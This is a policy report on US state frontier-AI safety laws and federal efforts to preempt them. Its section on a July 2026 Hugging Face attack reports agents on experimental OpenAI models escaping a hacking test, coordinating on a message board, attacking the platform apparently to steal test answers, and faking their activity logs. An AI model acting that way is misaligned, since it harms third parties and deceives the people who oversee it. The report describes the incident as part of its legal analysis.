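SB 53 began in January 2025 as a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties that summer, after the expert report. In July he also added mandatory outside audits, but the legislature removed them before the final vote, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Other late changes, listed in an analysis for the California State Assembly, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, let companies withhold their assessments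 of internally used models from the public, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, the youth-led group Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. They returned to the same legislature and governor with a smaller request, unlike the smoke campaigners in Ley and Weber's study, who changed venue after a defeat. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it.

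The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53, arguing that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and builds rules around demonstrated risks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes nearly the opposite view, noting that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough". CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law, so Newsom might well have vetoed a bill with compulsory audits too. But Illinois has since enacted such audits, which suggests that the obstacle was partly specific to California.

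SB 53's first binding duties took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year after the bill was introduced. Counting from SB 1047 is fairer, because advocates' work began before SB 53, and gives almost 23 months. Either way, it was faster than Vermont's food-labeling law or New York City's hiring law. SB 53 has no expiry date, so the main threat to its durability is a federal law that displaces it.

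A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. The veto delayed mandatory safety plans by one year, from January 2025 under SB 1047 to January 2026 under SB 53. The two-year estimate is about right or too low for audits, which California still does not require.

### Who receives the reports

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires, receives the incident reports and confidential summaries of large developers' risk assessments for models they use internally. *SB 53* exempts both from the state's public records law. It doesn't authorize the office to test models or demand the evidence behind the summaries.

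The office has begun to hire specialists. Michael Chen joined after working, while at the University of Oxford, on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53. The state competes with AI companies for such people. Among the study's other contributors, Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

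Few advocates work on AI safety legislation in California. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026) repeats an estimate that they amount to the equivalent of 15 people working full time. If that is roughly right, one or two more could make a noticeable difference.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they used a software flaw to get onto the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board, which they used to communicate, and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test.

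At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the four categories. The deception category is less clear. METR's investigators later reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and a hacking test is not obviously designed to provoke deception of the developer. The state could still argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

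Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had risen.

The hearing also cast doubt on whether any companies follow SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 should be well suited to punishing a company for breaking its own published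 commitments, but the attorney general appears not to have brought any case under it so far.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### The suit against OpenAI

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the attack and had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early October. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only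 when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The complaint's caption lists two older laws and not SB 53. The first, the state's unfair competition law, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in any industry. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in how they count violations. They can, for instance, count each customer a company misled. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the total could far exceed SB 53's $1 million. The second, public nuisance law, lets a court order a defendant to remove a hazard. Ten California cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

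Most states have similar laws, so an attorney general elsewhere could bring such a case without waiting for a legislature. But courts have not settled whether an AI company's testing can be a public nuisance, and such suits usually come after something has gone wrong. SB 53 requires precautions in advance, but it would have been a poor basis for this case if the Office of Emergency Services was right that the attack did not have to be reported.

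The state also had trouble getting information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). His office still learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

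### Whether one state can bind the industry

The Carnegie Endowment describes California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in the state, and no large developer would willingly give up its customers there. The powers California has because developers are located there differ from those it has because they want access to its market.

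California can regulate what happens inside a company located there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so a law that only set conditions for selling a model would not have covered them. State investigators can also subpoena a local company more easily than a distant one.

However, companies can leave California. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Bonta's office obtained a promise in October 2025 that OpenAI would stay in the state. He had the leverage to get this promise because OpenAI began as a charity and needed his agreement to restructure. He doesn't have that leverage over most other developers.

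California's power over companies based elsewhere, such as Microsoft and Amazon, depends on its market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. By the same reasoning, California can probably require a safety framework from a company that offers its models to Californians. It is less clear that the state could regulate an experiment in Seattle on a model that never goes on sale.

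The market argument is weakest for developers abroad that let anyone download their models. Californians can use a Chinese model whose maker has no office, staff or paying customers in the state, and the revenue test may exempt the company from the main duties anyway. Wiener told Mission Local that "countless" downloadable models were already available and that many came from overseas. California can therefore bind nearly all the companies with the most advanced models, but few of the foreign developers some months behind them.

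### Secrets and testing capacity

Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, still argues that regulation belongs at the federal level, where a new institute could oversee how companies train their models. Unlike California, the federal government also holds classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. The federal advantage is close to decisive for nuclear weapons, because federal law keeps design information secret and a state employee without clearance could not judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb.

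Much of the work doesn't require secret information, though. Anyone with access to the records can check whether a company followed its own framework, whether its test environment was secure and how often its agents escaped. The federal agreements are voluntary, but a state can compel a company to act. A state can also make developers pay for testing by outside auditors, as SB 1047 would have done, and accept federal results where only federal experts can judge. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

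California is slowly building a supply of auditors. Moses lists two further laws. One creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, with criteria due in May 2027, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend whether to require independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, shutdown capability and wider incident reporting. SB 1047 had included most of these measures in some form.

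On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and a new legislature will decide on them. A bill they pass in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. To bind companies sooner, the legislature would generally need to pass it by a two-thirds vote or act through the state budget.

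## New York and Illinois: other states adopt and change California's model

Two states have followed California with laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027. States that adopt California's car standards must copy them exactly, but New York and Illinois did not have to match California's SB 53. Both still adopted most of its definitions and duties, and New York did so after first passing a much tougher bill.

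### New York passes one law and replaces it

The RAISE Act initially resembled SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the New York State Senate in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. A version the Senate printed on 3 June required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Legislators cut both provisions before passing the bill on 12 June.

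As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) still went well beyond what California enacted that autumn. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to adopt "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and barred them from deploying a model that would create such a risk.

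The bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that by then technology companies had lobbied against it and she had proposed scaling it back. On 19 December she signed the June text unchanged, after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original duties with new ones. The December law was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so for about a week in March New York formally banned the deployment of unreasonably risky models.

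| | Printed 3 June 2025 | Passed 12 June, signed 19 December 2025 | Replacement signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Same | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
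| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, states that New York passed an audit requirement and lost it in later negotiations. But the printed bills show that legislators removed the requirement before passage, and so before Hochul began bargaining. The ban and most of the fines were removed in the bargaining with her.

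Hochul gave two reasons for the changes. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also wanted New York to build on California's framework and create a "unified benchmark", according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Gounardes, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), celebrated a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The companies failed to prevent a law, but the final text is far closer to what they could accept than the version the legislature passed.

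New York still improved on California in some ways. It kept the 72-hour deadline and a higher fine for repeat violations. To run the law, it also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already enforces cybersecurity rules on them. Large developers must pay for the office and file a statement every two years naming their main owners. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. In California, such changes would generally need a new statute.

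Aligning with California also had a drawback that became visible only later. The June text counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as a reportable incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The replacement uses SB 53's four categories, which California's officials decided did not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. New York therefore replaced a definition that would probably have covered such an attack with one that may not.

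### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois legislators considered very different bills in early 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), a House bill, took its title from California's act and would have created a public computing service called ILCompute, named after California's CalCompute. It went to the House Rules Committee in February. A Senate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

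SB 315 was the bill that passed, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in late May (AnIntent, *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, 2026, citing NBC News). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

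Incident reporting, whistleblower protections and company filings start in January 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start on 1 January 2028. The delay matters mostly for the audits, because large developers must already publish frameworks under SB 53.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to staff or contractors with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, plus any other material the auditor reasonably needs. It can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30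 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit tests whether the company has met the act's requirements, including following its own framework. It does not test whether that framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises could pass. Still, an auditor could have helped settle the dispute over OpenAI's Astra models by asking to see the promised risk assessments.

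Illinois succeeded where California and New York had backed down, partly because the opposition was smaller. NYU Stern's centre describes a fierce technology lobby against SB 315, but one that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 a year earlier. The Hugging Face attack cannot explain the change, because both chambers had voted by the end of May. Legislators also made concessions. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments responded to Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor and how companies could protect secrets, ruled out private lawsuits, and moved a starting date from 2027 to 2028.

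SB 315 also bars cities from regulating frontier models, as SB 53 largely does. New York's act has no such clause, so New York City could still try to regulate them.

### How the text spreads

Illinois combined provisions from California and New York in its law. Its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a reportable incident come from California. Its 72-hour deadline, higher fine for repeat violations, ownership filings and fees match New York's final act. Its audit clause opens in nearly the same words as one that New York's legislators deleted in June 2025, which resembled a clause in California's SB 1047. A provision that fails in one state can therefore succeed in another, so advocates have reason to keep drafts of clauses that legislators remove.

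CSIS attributes the convergence partly to the people involved. State legislators have coordinated their bills, many advocacy groups have worked on several of them, and the same few companies have lobbied on all of them. CSIS also suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a lock-in effect, since the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. That is plausible for New York, where the governor named California as her model, but lobbying probably contributed too, because companies that had accepted SB 53 had an obvious interest in getting the same terms elsewhere.

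As of June 2026, neither Michigan nor Massachusetts had passed its frontier bill. Massachusetts S 2630 closely follows SB 53, with the same revenue test, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and optional audits. Michigan HB 4668 follows the older approach. It covers companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing and at least $5 million on a single model. It requires outside audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS described the bill as far from final approval and thought the audit requirement might be dropped, as it was in California.

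### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
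| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
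| Company filings and fees | No | Every two years | Every year |

CSIS lists Illinois's deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

The laws probably cover the same companies, but outsiders can't be sure which ones. CSIS counted three models above the threshold in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. That count is almost certainly too low, because developers rarely publish their training compute and the laws include compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York and Illinois also apply their main penalties only to large developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law but owe no penalty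 under those provisions.

### How much of a patchwork exists

Lawyers who advise technology companies describe these laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes them as essentially a national framework. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as an addition to "an emerging patchwork" of state AI laws.

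As the laws stand, a company can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point. New York and Illinois require a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and California allows 15 days, so a developer that sends the same short report to all three within 72 hours complies everywhere. It can also publish one framework, because the ten topics that New York and Illinois require are the same almost word for word, and both lists follow California's SB 53. One yearly audit satisfies Illinois and breaks no rule elsewhere. Levi and colleagues' word therefore fits state AI law in general, with its separate rules on hiring, chatbots and synthetic media, better than it fits frontier safety.

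The remaining differences are mostly extra paperwork, but some could grow. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each topic, and its new office can add requirements by regulation. The three states' agencies may also interpret identical wording differently. If AI agents attacked another company in 2027, New York could treat the attack as a reportable deception of the developer even if California again did not. A large developer that failed to report one incident could owe $1 million in each state, and up to $7 million across the three for a later failure. That is still less than the $10 million that New York's first version would have allowed for a single first violation.

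New York, like California, will accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal one is about as strict. Illinois will accept compliance with federal law in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal law requires equivalent outside audits. These clauses would reduce duplication without Congress preempting state law.

The debate over compliance costs has had very little data. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, defends state laws and calls the cost "a rounding error" for the largest firms, but he gives no figures. The size of the companies supports him. If each additional state law required ten more staff at $500,000 a year each, the $5 million annual cost would be about 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.05 percent for one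 with revenue of $10 billion. The staffing figure is invented and probably generous, since most of the work for New York repeats the work for California. Developers may care more about a delayed release or a stricter duty in some future law, which a count of compliance staff would not measure.

### The argument over state action

The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein and the policy analyst Dean Ball accept that AI could cause disasters and that some targeted rules are necessary, but they oppose state laws that would impose such rules. In the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier attacked the RAISE Act, while Ball and Rozenshtein had called in 2024 for federal preemption of state AI regulation.

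Five days after the RAISE Act passed, Peter Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, summarised critics' objections and replied to them in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025). Frazier objected that words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous, that New York's attorney general had too few resources and might use them badly, and that the fines were too large for small companies and too small for large ones. He also worried about a shortage of auditors, although the version that passed no longer required audits. Ball and Rozenshtein had raised similar points about SB 1047, adding that one state's view of the right balance of risk "may not be representative of the country as a whole".

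Salib thinks these criticisms are often true but don't justify opposing the bills. Every law contains some vague terms, every regulator has limited resources, and any fixed cost weighs more on a small firm. Flexible terms can be an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions. He argues that critics should reject a state bill only if they can describe a better law and have reason to expect Congress to pass it. In June 2025 they had no such reason, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules and the proposal before Congress was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

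He also argues that the first state law cannot create a patchwork. Other states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write an incompatible one, and if bad laws did multiply, Congress could still preempt them. Allowing a state law therefore keeps both options open, while a moratorium closes one immediately. The weakness in this argument is that a state law also changes the later negotiation in Congress, since opponents may find the state's approach harder to remove after companies and other states have organised around it.

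Events have supported Salib's forecast about copying. Illinois largely copied earlier laws, and New York rewrote its own to match California's. But California's SB 53 became the model, rather than New York's RAISE Act, which Salib was defending.

Governor Hochul agreed with the complaint about vagueness. She replaced the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk with a list of things to publish, which is clearer but much weaker. The Hugging Face attack then showed a drawback of that precision, because a vaguer rule might have covered the attack.

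The evidence on state resources is mixed. California's attorney general sued OpenAI within four months of the attack, which few critics would have predicted, though he did so under older laws. New York and Illinois have tried to solve the funding problem by charging developers, but nobody can judge the result until their offices have operated for some time.

Ball and Rozenshtein's concern about representation is harder to dismiss, because California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the country's population and all have Democratic governors. Yet no member of the Illinois House voted against SB 315. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a discussion draft that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released in June 2026 also includes many of the same duties. The three states' view of the risk now looks less unusual than it did in 2024.

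Others object that states will do too little. After the veto of SB 1047, Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert (2025) argued in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* that states would be less able to resist pressure from the AI industry. They also warned that states might struggle to implement a patchwork of rules, and that leaving policy to them would weaken American leadership and diplomacy on AI. The patchwork has so far been milder than they feared, at least for frontier safety.

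Their point about pressure has held up much better. California lost its audit requirements twice, and New York lost its audit requirements, its ban on risky deployments and at least nine-tenths of its maximum fines. Illinois is the main exception, but the two best-known developers did not join the opposition there. Advocates should probably expect a state bill to lose its strongest provisions unless at least one major developer accepts them. The states' concessions don't show whether Congress would resist pressure better, because Congress has not yet passed a frontier safety law to compare.

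## Attempts in Washington to stop state AI laws, 2025–2026

While California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws, Republican leaders in Washington tried to stop states from enforcing such laws. They failed twice in Congress in 2025, and President Donald Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. None of the three attempts would have replaced the state laws with a binding federal safety duty on developers. So far they have not directly removed any state law, although Colorado repealed the broadest one while the Justice Department was challenging it in court.

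### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to their main budget bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said later that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

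The moratorium would have immediately suspended New York City's hiring law and blocked enforcement of SB 53 and the RAISE Act until 2035.

In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes clauses with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, instead required states to pause their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording could also endanger states' shares of the existing $42 billion broadband programme.

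Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's 2024 law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. It exempted laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups objected that this condition would undo the exemption, and Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

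That margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and until then the outcome had depended on a handful of Republicans. They responded mostly to pressure from their own states. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written against the moratorium, as had 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators from all fifty states. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times, while most large technology companies wanted some form of preemption.

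AI safety groups were a small part of this coalition, and most of its members wanted to protect children, artists or the powers of states. A better-drafted exemption might have satisfied many of them without protecting frontier safety laws.

### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, using the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering it, and on 18 November Trump urged Congress to put a single federal standard in that bill or pass one separately. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose the measure, and some Republican governors also objected. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for it, and the text that Congress released five days later left it out.

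### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump signed his order four days after that. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and argues that fifty different sets of rules are hardest on start-ups. It singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the ban may force models to give false results. The order gives federal agencies seven tasks.

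| Tool | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Formed in January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late April |
| Notice denying leftover broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Not issued by late September |
| Review of whether other grants can carry similar conditions | None | No known grant withheld |
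| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Waits for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on laws that alter models' "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |
| Recommended legislation | None | Released on 20 March |

The FCC standard is the tool aimed most directly at laws like SB 53, because it would replace state disclosure rules with a federal one. Its deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, so a late list delays this tool as well. The FCC's authority over AI models is also doubtful, since Congress created the agency to regulate communications by wire and radio. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not forbid state net neutrality rules in an area where it had disclaimed the power to regulate.

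The order tells the president's advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions resemble the offer to Blackburn and also leave out catastrophic risk. They apply to the advisers' legislative proposal but not to the task force, although the White House has said it won't target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

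The White House's March 2026 proposal was a set of recommendations to Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the proposal would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalising developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep their general laws and zoning powers. A statute that followed these recommendations would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but not town bans on data centers in Ohio. The White House also advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Congress has since considered bills that combine preemption with federal duties on developers.

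### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

An executive order is an instruction to federal employees. Only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them can override state law. Trump's order is none of these, so a company that California sued under SB 53 could not cite it as a defense. Trump acknowledges this limit in the order by asking Congress for a statute and telling the Commerce Department to restrict broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Congress had also twice dropped proposals to block state AI laws that year, which makes it harder to argue that an older statute already gave the administration this power.

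To overturn a state law, the administration or a company therefore has to persuade a court that it violates existing law. A conflict with a federal statute can be enough. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law requiring large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, so there is little federal law for a state law like SB 53 to conflict with.

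The FTC has looked for a conflict between state AI laws and its own founding act, which bans deceptive business practices. The theory is that a developer cannot obey both if a state law makes its model change a true answer, because the change would deceive users. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2–0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed statement of this theory, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted". The statement was still a proposal in late November.

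The theory looks weak even against Colorado. Its 2024 act required reasonable care to avoid discrimination and did not order anyone to give false answers. A developer that tells users how it adjusts its model is not obviously deceiving them either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, went slightly too far when it told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law, because a formal FTC rule can displace a state law that directly conflicts with it. But a policy statement isn't such a rule and does not bind courts. The theory also does not apply to a duty to publish a safety framework, because that duty doesn't change a model's answers.

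The order also says that some state laws regulate beyond their states' borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, that argument has been weak against state laws that treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike.

Free speech challenges are a bigger danger to frontier AI laws, because these laws mostly require companies to publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, since this forced them to take positions on contested questions. Courts are more lenient when a state requires plain facts about a product. A safety framework is closer to plain facts because it mostly describes a company's own tests and precautions, though an estimate of how likely a model is to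 cause a catastrophe is partly an opinion.

### What the courts have done

The closest test of that question is a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, and a federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026, according to PPC Land. xAI appealed, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal, arguing that transparency is "an important governmental interest" (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A win for xAI would give companies an argument to reuse against SB 53's publication duties, while a loss would make the California, New York and Illinois laws easier to defend.

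xAI's second suit, which it filed on 9 April 2026, was against Colorado. It claimed that the state's AI Act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain that the department relied on equal protection alone. It argued that the act pushed developers to discriminate in order to avoid unequal results, and that an exception for diversity programmes permitted discrimination openly. Its filing left out the effects on other states, which had been a central complaint of Trump's order. Equal protection arguments would be of little use against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

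In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on technology that makes realistic nude images from ordinary photographs, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department again took the company's side, this time by filing a statement of interest (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not decide whether the ban violates free speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the ban is too broad, so xAI's appeal may still succeed.

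In June 2026 the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to take a state to court over an AI law or to withhold money (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). That is accurate only if joining xAI's Colorado case does not count as taking a state to court. So far, the administration has supported a private company's suits, and no court has accepted its arguments.

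### The broadband money

Grants let the federal government influence states without winning a lawsuit. Congress may attach conditions to its money if it states them clearly, if they relate to the purpose of the grant, and if the sum is not so large that states have no real choice. Cruz's version of the moratorium would have come from Congress, but the executive order relies on the 2021 infrastructure law, which created the broadband programme. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, said in Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) that the law "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI."

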